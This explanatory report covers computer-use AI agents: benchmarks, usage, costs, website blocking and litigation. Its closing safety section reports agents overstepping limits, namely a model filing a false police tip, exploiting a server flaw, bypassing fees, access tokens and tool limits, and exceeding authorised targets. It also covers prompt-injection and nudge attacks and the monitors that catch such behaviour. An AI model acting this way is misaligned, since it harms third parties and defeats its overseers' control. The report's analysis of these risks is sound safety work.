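When the June agents failed, it was rarely because they couldn't operate the screen. Agents have since become even better at finding targets on the screen. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests this skill in professional software, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.9%. In OSWorld 2.0, many failures happened because agents lost track of what the task required.

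Agents dropped constraints stated in the instructions, such as a file format or file-naming rule. In the expense claim, Opus 4.7 gathered much of the evidence correctly over a long series of screens, but it got exact daily allowances and attachments wrong before submitting the form. The researchers blame how agents store such details, often only in compressed notes or in their own past reasoning.

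Agents also missed changes that happened during a task. In a purchase-order task, a chat message overrides an earlier rule while the agent is reading a different request, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted vendors. The agents tended to treat the first version of the rules as final, and they often didn't redo decisions affected by later evidence. The dentist errand could go wrong in the same way if Sam emailed "Thursday doesn't work for me" while the agent was still on the clinic's website.

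When information was missing, agents often guessed. In one task, the agent has to apply for a visa document that requires evidence of the applicant's finances. Some of the evidence is missing, and the agent is supposed to ask the simulated user for it. In the weaker runs, the agent submitted an incomplete application without asking. On the six tasks that call for a question to the user, Opus 4.7 had a higher partial score than GPT-5.5, 52.0% to 43.1%, but with so few tasks the difference may not mean much.

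Many agents also skipped the final check and treated pressing "Submit" as proof that the work was right. Sometimes they submitted even after they had detected a problem.

The models worked in different ways, which affected how they failed. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct commands to programs, while Opus 4.7 split its effort about equally between those methods and working through the screen. In the purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one approval.

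Some tasks that people found easy were hard for agents. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, agents did badly on 44% and well on only 11%. In one task, an advertisement on a travel site keeps moving around the page. A person follows it with the mouse and closes it. An agent takes a screenshot and decides where to click, but by the time it clicks, the advertisement has moved. Longer reasoning can make this worse because it adds delay.

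OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra does better on several of these failures. It says the model asks focused questions when the answer could change the result, and takes in new requirements without losing track of the original request. OpenAI is describing its own product and gives no rates for each kind of failure, but the rise in partial scores since June is consistent with its claims.

### Everyday requests and more websites

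OSWorld 2.0's tasks are unusually long and take place mostly in desktop programs and on copies of websites. Other recent tests cover shorter requests and a wider range of sites.

The 300 tasks in WebArena-Pro run on 20 practice sites modeled on services such as Slack, Figma and Airbnb. About a third involve more than one site, the kind of task on which NorthCUA did much worse, and 79 require information from audio or video. In one, the agent has to send Mike a message recommending a rock song for someone going through a breakup. The best score reported in *WebArena-Pro* (November 2026) was 62.3%, reached by both GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each running in its developer's coding harness. An earlier agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 37.0%. The best agents in a general-purpose web harness reached 30.3%, but they also used different models, so it is unclear how much of the gap was due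 to the harness.

On the live web, a request can have many good answers. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 77 requests of the kind people might give an assistant, such as finding a bag under $75 that suits a full day of backpacking. The agent can choose any bag that meets those requirements. Separate checks examine things such as arithmetic and whether the pages an agent cites support its claims. A model judge then uses the findings to score each part of the result from 1 to 5. To pass, a result needs at least 85% overall and no part below 3. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place, each passing 42 of the 77 tasks (54.5%). Across all 23 combinations of agent and model, 32.3% of runs passed.

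Even the better agents lost most of their points on research, often because they claimed more than the cited page supported. Cheaper agents lost many points for missing files, wrong formats and needs they hadn't looked into. For example, a good plan for someone moving from Florida to Minnesota should cover how to prepare for the cold, even if the user doesn't mention it. Reasoning effort also mattered. GPT-6 Sol passed 29.9% of tasks at low effort and 45.5% at its highest setting.

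*WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) covers far more of the web, with 1,550 tasks on 800 live sites. In some tasks, the agent only has to reach the right page, with or without written instructions for the site. In others, it also has to extract the right answer, which may be in a document or a chart. Dong and colleagues found large differences between these kinds of task and concluded that success at reaching pages doesn't predict whether an agent will be useful in practice. WebFovea's second-place score in the WebRetriever Challenge, 57 on 100 hidden tasks, is consistent with the results on EverydayBench.

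Of these benchmarks, agents score lowest on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work, separately from its computer-use tests. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 31.4%, Claude Opus 5 26.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol 18.1% and Claude Fable 5 17.4%. GPT-6 Astra more than doubled the score of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but was still below 50%.

### Why the scores differ so much

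The same model can look excellent or mediocre depending on the test. These are Claude Fable 5.1's scores, along with one for Claude Fable 5, an earlier version:

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified (Fable 5, August 2026) | 86.0% |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial score (September) | 77.9% |
| EverydayBench (November) | 54.5% |
| OSWorld 2.0, full completion (September) | 41.7% |
| AutomationBench (September) | 31.4% |

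Task length explains much of the gap between scores on OSWorld-Verified and full-completion rates on OSWorld 2.0. Using live websites also affects scores, because the right answer can change when a site does. Huang and colleagues rejudged the same set of finished results over time. The average score fell from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and to 61.4% after 30, only because the web pages had changed. They found no such decline when they ran three agents afresh a month apart.

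An agent's score can depend as much on the grading as on the work. The most extreme example is KNOWS, a set of 110 browser tasks that each end in a document, spreadsheet or slide presentation. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the best agent fully completed fewer than 3% of the tasks, although its partial scores ranged from about 35% to 70%, depending on the measure. One task is to make a seventh-grade presentation on the history of video games, with the title in large, bold, dark-orange text, each citation in the lower left and each picture on the right with a credit below it. The agents had the most trouble with visual layout and with staying faithful to their sources, and the results were often unusable.

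However, the 3% figure is probably too low. The video-game task has 22 checks, and an agent has to pass them all. Gill and colleagues found that their checks agreed with an expert on 82% of 100 sampled judgments. If the checks wrongly failed 5% of correct items, a flawless presentation would pass all 22 only about a third of the time (0.95²² = 0.32). Any test that requires passing many checks has this problem, including OSWorld 2.0, although its researchers looked specifically for checks that rejected correct work.

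How strict a test should be depends on what the user needs. A teacher can move a misplaced picture in a few seconds, but an accountant who finds one wrong amount in an expense claim may have to recheck all of it.

### Is computer use solved?

Commentators disagree about how well agents work. Steelman Labs published an article in July 2026 titled "Computer use is far from solved", and in September Leon Furze published one titled "Computer Using AI is Solved". The dates may explain some of the disagreement, because the best listed partial score on OSWorld 2.0 rose by more than 20 points between June and early September.

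There is a strong case that short tasks are solved. Agents have passed the human score on OSWorld-Verified by a wide margin, and they can usually choose a sensible next action and point to the right button. They have also become much better at answering hard research questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5% on BrowseComp. A year earlier, UI-TARS-2 scored 29.6% on the English questions.

But people have declared success too early on this kind of evidence before. When GPT-5.4 passed the human score in March 2026, Future Humanism wrote that AI agents had become "a practical workforce". Three months later, the newer GPT-5.5 finished 13% of OSWorld 2.0's tasks. Fable 5.1's 41.7% is much better, but an agent that leaves more than half of its tasks incomplete would still need close supervision.

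The people who publish these scores also have a stake in the results. OpenAI chose which tests to include on the launch page where it calls GPT-6 Astra the world's best computer-use model. Researchers who build a new test want it to be hard enough to separate the best agents. XLANG Lab kept only long tasks with many connected steps, so the low scores were partly due to that choice, and they don't show how often such tasks come up in ordinary work.

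OpenAI's plans suggest that it considers the problem unfinished. Its *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (October 2026) describes working with a maker of contract software to turn difficult contracting work into training tasks. The aims include teaching models to follow a company's business rules and to check that their work meets the original requirements, two of the things agents did badly in June.

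Whether a job as short as the dentist errand counts as solved depends on how often someone needs it done. An agent that got each step right 99% of the time would complete the errand's dozen or so actions about 89% of the time. A patient who moves two appointments a year would see a failure every four or five years, but a receptionist who handed over 40 such changes a day would have four or five failures to find and correct daily.

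## Who uses these agents, and do they save work?

Anthropic let developers try computer use in October 2024, two years after Adept's ACT-1 demonstrations. Google presented Project Mariner, a browser agent, as a research prototype that December. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, which worked in a browser on OpenAI's own machines, at first only for subscribers paying $200 a month. That July, OpenAI combined Operator with a research tool to make ChatGPT agent, and later closed the Operator site.

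Other products put the agent in the user's own browser, where the user is already logged in to email and shops. Perplexity, known for its AI search engine, released a browser called Comet to its $200-a-month subscribers in July 2025 and to everyone in October. OpenAI launched its own browser later that month, as Axios reported in *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025).

In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI told users that Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026, less than ten months after its launch. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Atlas browser after just eight months*, its features moved to a Chrome extension. ChatGPT's desktop app also gained a "Computer Use" feature that can click, type and move files in the background, once or on a schedule. Neither reported explanation for the shutdown concerns how well the agent worked.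 The Keyword quotes an internal memo in which Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, wrote that the company was "spreading our efforts across too many apps and stacks". The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) adds that OpenAI was cutting side projects to compete with Anthropic.

By then, computer use was becoming one ability among several in general models. GPT-6 Astra, for example, also writes code and does mathematics. Meta's Muse, a personal assistant launched in September 2026, can shop for its users.

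### What people delegate

*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) uses Perplexity's own records to give a detailed view of what people ask a web agent to do. The study covers hundreds of millions of requests made in Perplexity's Comet browser between July and October 2025. It counts a request as agentic if the assistant took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as a calendar, but not if it only ran a web search. Five of the six authors work at Perplexity, which has an interest in showing that its agent is popular, but outsiders don't have access to records like these.

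They drew a random sample of 100,000 people who had used the agent and sorted all of their agentic requests by topic:

| Topic | Share of requests | Largest uses |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 36% | Editing documents (8%), managing accounts (7%) |
| Learning and research | 21% | Courses (13%), research (8%) |
| Media | 16% | Social media (7%) |
| Shopping | 10% | Goods (9%) |

About 55% of the requests were personal, 30% professional and 16% educational.

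The study has no category for routine work, but the most common tasks give some idea of it. Six of the top ten are finding or summarizing information, such as products, research or social media posts. Buying a product, booking a flight and sending an email are not in the top ten, so each made up less than 3.3% of requests. Editing documents (6.6%) and changing account settings or profiles (4.3%) are closer to office chores. So people in this period used the agent more for reading than for errands like the dentist appointment, where a mistake has consequences.

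The most common task, at 9.4%, was help with course exercises, so the agent saved students some work they were supposed to do themselves. The study covered the start of the autumn term, and Perplexity had given university students early access.

The first group to get Comet made nine times as many agentic requests per user as the October group. But the first group had access for about five times as long, so the difference per day may have been less than twofold. People in digital technology made 30% of the requests and students made 16%. People in marketing and sales made 46% more requests than expected from their share of users.

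Yang and colleagues used automatic classifiers, whose labels matched those in a checked set of 1,000 requests 81% to 89% of the time. They left out corporate accounts, and they warn that the product's early users were probably more technical than average.

Data from 2026 covers companies better but web agents less well. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and Rakholia (2026) studied ChatGPT's business customers up to March 2026. One sample included over 1,500 organizations and 17 million messages. Employees in many jobs and at all levels used ChatGPT for writing, technical work, communication and combining information, and those early in their careers used it especially heavily. The researchers concluded that firms are still learning how to fit AI into their work. The data covers all uses of ChatGPT, including ordinary questions.

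Use is also very uneven. In *How enterprises put AI to work*, OpenAI reports that the top tenth of firms generate 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms. Tokens are a poor measure of finished work, though, because an agent that keeps repeating a useless click also generates many of them. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's coding and work agent Codex, reports that individual users have often made it only a limited part of how they work.

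Usage figures show that people find agents worth trying, but not that agents save them time, since a person may start an agent, wait ten minutes and then finish the job by hand.

### How long agents take

In 2025, agents' slowness was a serious problem. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, a task that should take a person less than 30 seconds.

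Researchers timed Agent S2, then a leading open-source agent, on 37 OSWorld tasks. Calling the large model to plan the next action and review the last one took 75% to 94% of the time, depending on the program. Finding the position of each click took 3% to 6%. Taking screenshots and carrying out the actions together took about 2% to 5%, so a faster computer or browser would have saved little time. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones because the agent sent the model the entire history at every step.

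Agents also took steps they didn't need. Abhyankar and colleagues listed the steps a person would take to complete each of OSWorld's 369 tasks and compared 16 agents' steps with them. Even the best agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. The top agent completed 42.5% of the tasks but scored 17.4% on the researchers' strictest measure of efficiency.

Agents have since become much faster. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A skilled person takes a median of about 1.6 hours on the full set of tasks, so the agent may now be more than twice as fast as a person on long tasks. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's times come from simulations on the offline subset. The agent also met only part of the requirements (a partial score of 72.6%), while people completed every task.

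The cost of running the model is modest for a short errand. OpenAI charges developers $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra. Suppose that the dentist errand takes 12 calls to the model, with an average of 8,000 input tokens and 250 output tokens per call, figures that are invented but plausible. The total is

12 × (8,000 × $10 + 250 × $50) / 1,000,000 = $1.11.

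Reusing stored input would make this cheaper. People who use the model through a ChatGPT subscription pay a fixed fee for use up to a limit.

### When is it worth delegating a task?

A user can do something else while the agent works, so the agent's speed often matters less than the time the user has to spend on describing, checking and repairing. Delegating saves time on average if

*d* + *c* + (1 − *p*) × *r* < *h*,

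where *d* is the time to describe the task, *c* the time to check the result, *p* the chance that the agent succeeds, *r* the time to repair a failure and *h* the time to do the task by hand.

Suppose that the dentist errand takes four minutes by hand, half a minute to describe and one minute to check. A failure costs ten minutes, because the patient has to call the clinic and write to Sam again. The agent then saves time only if

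0.5 + 1 + 10 × (1 − *p*) < 4,

which means that it has to succeed more than 75% of the time. With an agent that succeeds 89% of the time, the rate for one that gets 99% of steps right, the patient would spend 2.6 minutes on average and save 1.4. That is less than three minutes a year for someone who moves two appointments, but almost an hour a day for a receptionist who moves 40.

If the user skips the check and an unnoticed failure causes a missed appointment that wastes an hour, the average rises to 0.5 + 0.11 × 60 = 7.1 minutes, nearly twice as long as doing the errand by hand.

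Longer tasks can be worth delegating even if the agent succeeds much less often. The table adds an expense claim that takes 96 minutes by hand and five minutes to describe. The checking and repair times are again invented.

| Task | Checking | Repairing a failure | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dentist errand | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 75% |
| Expense claim, easy to check, failures redone from scratch | 20 minutes | 96 minutes | 26% |
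| Expense claim, hard to check, failures redone from scratch | 60 minutes | 96 minutes | 68% |
| Expense claim, easy to check, failures mostly usable | 20 minutes | 40 minutes | Any |

In the last row, the user saves time even if the agent never finishes the claim, because correcting its work is much quicker than starting over. In June 2026, the best agent fully completed 20.6% of OSWorld 2.0's tasks, too few to save time in either case where the user has to redo failures from scratch. Claude Fable 5.1's 41.7% in September would be enough if the claim is easy to check, but not if checking takes an hour. Better agents therefore save much more time if they also make their work easy to check, for instance by listing each amount next to its receipt.

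### Why websites resist

An agent that saves time for its user can cost a website money. Amazon, for example, sells advertising alongside its products, and an agent searching for a phone charger doesn't need the advertisements. SiliconANGLE (2025) suggested that Amazon's real reason for opposing shopping agents might be that it could lose tens of billions of dollars in advertising revenue.

The mildest defense is robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that automated visitors should avoid. Modern Retail (2025) reported that Amazon had used this file to tell two more of OpenAI's programs to stay away, one that fetches live pages for ChatGPT users and one that supports its search engine. But as EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out, the file isn't legally binding, and a program can ignore it.

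To block an agent, a website first has to recognize it. Browsers identify themselves with a short text called a user-agent string, which could also indicate that an agent is in control. If it doesn't, the website can look for unusual behavior. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested browser agents from Google, Anthropic and Perplexity on online surveys, where researchers need to know that a person is answering. The agents typed and clicked in distinctive ways that websites could detect.

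Asking the agents whether they had used a language model was less dependable. Perplexity's agent reported using one in 27 of the 28 surveys it completed, but the agents' answers were inconsistent overall. Instructions to avoid detection often backfired because they led the agents to infer that the survey required authentic answers. With those instructions, Claude completed only three surveys and Perplexity's agent only two.

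This kind of detection can't tell a dishonest survey respondent from a patient whose agent is rescheduling an appointment, so a clinic that blocks all automated visitors blocks both.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main legal fight over web agents concerns Perplexity's browser, Comet. Before its release, Amazon told Perplexity that it could not send AI products into the store. Amazon's complaint alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to get around it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed how Comet identified itself. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon sued on 4 November, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet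 was doing the shopping.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, a district judge sided with Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes her order, which barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and required Perplexity to destroy the data they had collected. An appeals court put the order on hold, then canceled it on 4 August.

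The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers when Comet shops. Comet runs on the user's computer but sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about what to click. Amazon argued that Perplexity was in control because its servers directed an assistant that acts autonomously. Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address at checkout without Apple accessing Amazon's computers.

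In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Smith (2026), writing for the court, agreed with Perplexity that the user accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The law is also mainly criminal, so courts resolve ambiguity in the defendant's favor, and Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access.

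The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon said the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option, but customers had chosen to use it and might not blame Amazon. Amazon also raised security risks, and Perplexity replied that Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce them and that it had dealt with any that existed.

The ruling is narrow. Smith wrote that it did not create a new legal regime for AI agents, and a footnote left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. The reasoning also depends on Comet running on the user's computer. An agent like Operator, whose browser ran on its developer's machines, does connect to the website directly, so a court could treat it differently.

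On 10 September, the appeals court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block Comet, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon changed its approach and filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

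Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse assistant on 20 September, the evening before it filed that complaint, because Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' passwords. Meta said at launch that Muse keeps such details in secure storage and can use them without seeing them. Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

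Amazon argues that a company making purchases for customers should act openly and respect a shop's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps should with restaurants. Perplexity answers that Amazon is protecting its own AI tools and its chance to "bombard" shoppers with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon's strongest point is that agents should identify themselves, because a shop that can't recognize an agent will find it harder to investigate a wrong order or a stolen account. But identification also makes it easy for a shop to block all competitors' agents. Companies are unlikely to identify their agents willingly unless shops accept some limits on blocking them.

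### Commands instead of clicks

With an interface made for agents, the dentist errand would take three commands, two like these and a third to the email service:

```
find_free_times(day: "11 March")
    result: 09:30, 15:00
move_appointment(booking: 4471, to: "11 March 09:30")
    result: moved
```

Developers often use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024, to describe such commands to a model. Many MCP tools are already available, and *How are AI agents used?* (2026) draws on 177,000 of them. Comet's assistant uses connectors of this kind for some email and calendar requests, so some of what Yang and colleagues counted as agentic use involved no clicking.

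A fairly small number of interfaces could cover much of what people do with agents now. In the Comet study, Google's document programs, email services, LinkedIn, YouTube and Amazon accounted for 43% of agentic requests, and the top 16 destinations for 64%. But requests to manage accounts, which are closer to the dentist errand, were spread much more widely, with the top five websites accounting for only 28%. Someone would have to build and maintain an interface for each remaining site, the same obstacle the Internet Softbot faced with its library of commands.

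Agents can do some of this work themselves. Bai and colleagues describe SkillWeaver, which explores a website, finds reusable procedures and stores them as commands. ActionEngine turns common sequences of clicks into programs, which cut its cost from $0.71 to $0.06 and its time from 237.5 to 118.3 seconds. The programs still depend on the website's screens, so a redesign can break them, just as it breaks an office script. The website can also still block them.

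An interface can also leave out information that a person would see on the page. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* notes that Instant Checkout, OpenAI's feature for buying products inside ChatGPT, had no information about whether an item was in stock.

The larger obstacle is commercial. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon's fight with Meta*, asks whether the largest companies can settle on common rules, who will pay whom when an agent buys something, and how many people really want software to shop for them. A dentist's clinic has little reason to object to agents, since it sells no advertising and each appointment a patient's agent moves saves it a phone call. Its problem is paying for the interface. Amazon can easily afford one but would want something in return for the advertising it loses. Until those problems are solved, agents will have to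 keep clicking through whichever of the two websites allow them.

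## What can go wrong when an agent acts in a user's accounts?

An agent in a logged-in browser can do almost anything its user can do there. For the dentist errand, the agent needs access to the patient's bookings and email, and neither the clinic nor Sam can easily tell its clicks and messages from the patient's own. If it acts wrongly, it can lose an appointment or send private information to a stranger, which is worse than wasting some time by failing to finish.

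This kind of harm has three main causes:

- **A mistake.** The agent clicks "Cancel" when it meant to click "Change".
- **Going too far.** The clinic's website doesn't allow changes at short notice, so the agent cancels the booking and makes a new one under a slightly different name.
- **An outsider.** Someone sends the patient an email, and the agent wrongly treats its text as an instruction.

### A false tip to the police

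On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), the model was assigned to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of those pages had a form for tips about the murder. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the message, which began "I may have information regarding this case" and described seeing someone near the street named on the page.

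No outsider had steered the model. Its instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and making destructive submissions, though Anthropic acknowledged that the instructions did not forbid submitting forms. Inventing text and pressing "Submit" would have been harmless on a MiniWoB page, but a false witness statement in a murder case is arguably destructive, so the model may have broken its instructions as well as misjudged the page.

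Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. The police had not noticed it because the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. The police called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable" and said companies must stop their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers this case and others, describes their real-world impact as minimal. That is fair in the case of the tip, but the spam filter prevented the harm, not the model or Anthropic, and officials have not explained why the filter caught the message. If the tip had reached a detective, someone might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist.

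### Working around restrictions

Anthropic's report describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token (a digital pass)
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that opens web pages

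*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) adds that one of the servers belonged to a university, and that a model queried a state agency's database without paying the agency's fee. Fortune reports that in another case, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. According to PyTorchKR's Korean-language summary of the report (2026), the cases Anthropic describes in detail arose during ordinary work such as searching the web, analyzing scientific data and filling in forms.

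Anthropic calls most of this behavior "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. It considers these cases much less severe than four earlier incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes those incidents.

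Persistence is hard to train away because agents also need it. An agent should look for another way to continue if a button doesn't respond, but it should stop if continuing would incur a fee that the user hasn't agreed to pay. A reward that depends only on the final result is the same whether the agent got past the broken button or the fee. Training therefore has to include tasks in which the right answer is to stop, similar to the impossible tasks in WebArena.

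Anthropic says it is changing its training to make such behavior less likely. It has also switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools reliably catch the behavior. The company says these tools blocked every case in the report, but that is a minimum requirement, and detecting a workaround nobody has seen before is harder. Customers can't switch off internet access in the same way, because a web agent needs it to do its job.

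The report shows that these things happen but not how often. Rijo points out that Anthropic investigated itself and did not say how many incidents there were, how many transcripts it reviewed or what share of runs was affected. The review began in July 2026 with cybersecurity tests and was still going on in October, when Anthropic was extending it to its own everyday use of Claude.

According to PyTorchKR's summary, Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some failures by stating the target, the permitted actions and the limits on network access more clearly. But it also expects vague requests every day in real use, so it wants several layers of defense. For example, a patient who asks an agent to move an appointment will not think to tell it not to register her as a new patient.

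### OpenAI's test of bad outcomes

OpenAI has published rates for a similar problem. Its internal safety benchmark for computer use measures how often an agent causes a bad outcome on tasks chosen because they tend to provoke misbehavior. Automatic review is a separate check that can refuse an action the agent proposes.

| Model | Bad outcomes | With automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
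| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | Not reported |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Users should not expect these rates, because ordinary tasks are less likely to provoke misbehavior and OpenAI ran the models without the confirmations its products normally require. It also used a simple harness that works with both companies' models, so each model might behave differently in its own company's products.

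The comparison between OpenAI's two models is more informative, because the same company tested both in the same way. Without review, the rate of bad outcomes fell from 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra, which is lower than Sol's rate with review. Review prevented about four-fifths of Sol's bad outcomes but only a quarter of Astra's. Astra's remaining failures may be harder for a reviewer to recognize, although the difference between 2.4% and 1.8% with review could also come from very few tasks.

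A second test gave models difficult or impossible cybersecurity tasks. Without the safeguards used in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

A company's own test can reveal a problem and show whether a new model has less of it. It is weaker evidence that the new model is safe, because the company chose the tasks, knew what kind of failure it was trying to remove and decided which results to publish. The ranking against Anthropic's models is especially open to doubt because OpenAI has a commercial interest in it. Outside researchers could resolve many of these doubts by running the same models on tasks that neither company has seen.

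### Why a page can give orders

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the user's request, the harness's rules and the contents of web pages as one long sequence of text and images, which it reads in much the same way. Nothing in that sequence physically separates instructions from information.

Databases once had a similar weakness: text typed into a form could run as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the typed text separately from the command, so the database never runs it. Language models have no equivalent separation. Developers mark which text comes from the user and which from a page, and they train models to weigh the two differently, but this training only makes a model likely to respect those marks, without guaranteeing it.

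The marks that show who wrote each part of the input can also be wrong. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) notes that many applications insert untrusted content into the part reserved for the user's messages. The model then can't reliably tell that the user didn't write it.

An agent also can't ignore every instruction on a page. The clinic's form might tell patients to enter dates in a certain format, or to call if the appointment is less than two days away, and the agent should follow both instructions. It has to judge whether an instruction is a normal part of the task the user gave it. People sometimes get this wrong too, as successful email scams show.

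In August 2025, when Anthropic began testing a version of Claude that works inside the Chrome browser, it reported that such attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without special defenses and 11.2% with them. The test had 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. That November, Anthropic reported a success rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with newer defenses, against an automated attacker that adapted its attempts. The two tests differed, so the figures don't measure the improvement exactly, and both models are now old.

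A failure rate of 1% would be excellent for moving appointments, but it is less reassuring for security. A mistake happens by chance, while an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

An attacker can also reach many people with a single page. If 100,000 agents read it, an attack that works 1% of the time will have about 1,000 victims. But most pages contain no attack, so these test results don't measure the risk of an average errand.

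### Pages designed to persuade

A website can influence an agent without giving it instructions. Shops have long used nudges, which steer people toward one option by changing how a page presents the choices, without removing any of them. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nudges also work on agents.

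Researchers adapted an earlier experiment on human shoppers and sent 3,600 agents through a simulated online grocery store. Each agent chose one product from each of six categories, for a total of 21,600 choices. The agents ran on six models, a larger and a smaller one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with reasoning either off or set to high. Some agents saw a page with no nudge, while others saw either a default, which is an option already selected for them, or a social nudge, which appeals to what other people do. The 36 combinations of model, reasoning setting and page type averaged 100 agents each.

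Defaults and social nudges both changed what the agents chose. More reasoning weakened the effect of defaults, mostly in the larger models, but strengthened the effect of social nudges, mostly in the smaller ones. More reasoning therefore doesn't make an agent resist influence in general.

Perhaps a model that reasons at length treats popularity as evidence of quality. This is sometimes sensible and doesn't necessarily harm the user, but the shop decides which products to present as popular, and its interests may differ from the user's. Halimeh and colleagues conclude that companies that delegate decisions to agents should treat page design as a matter of governance as well as ease of use.

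Nudges probably affect an agent less when the user's request is specific. The patient asked for a morning appointment, so a form with 15:00 already selected shouldn't matter. If she had asked for "any time on Thursday", the agent might have accepted the clinic's default time.

### Defenses and what they cost

Training is the only defense that changes what the agent tries to do. It doesn't interrupt the user, and the difference between OpenAI's two models suggests that it can reduce all three causes of harm. But some failures remain, and nobody can list in advance the situations in which they will occur. A model trained to be very cautious may also stop at harmless obstacles, such as a cookie notice.

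Classifiers are separate models that look for signs of trouble. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that detects when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built it for evaluations, where ending a task does little harm. OpenAI also uses classifiers on its customers' work. They check GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and actions. If they find a problem, ChatGPT users may have to review the action before the agent continues, and for developers who use the API, the task stops.

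OpenAI acknowledges that these checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Long tasks suffer most. Suppose that a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless actions, an invented figure, and that its errors are independent:

| Task | Actions | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Dentist errand | 12 | 6% |
| Long OSWorld 2.0 task | 318 | 80% |

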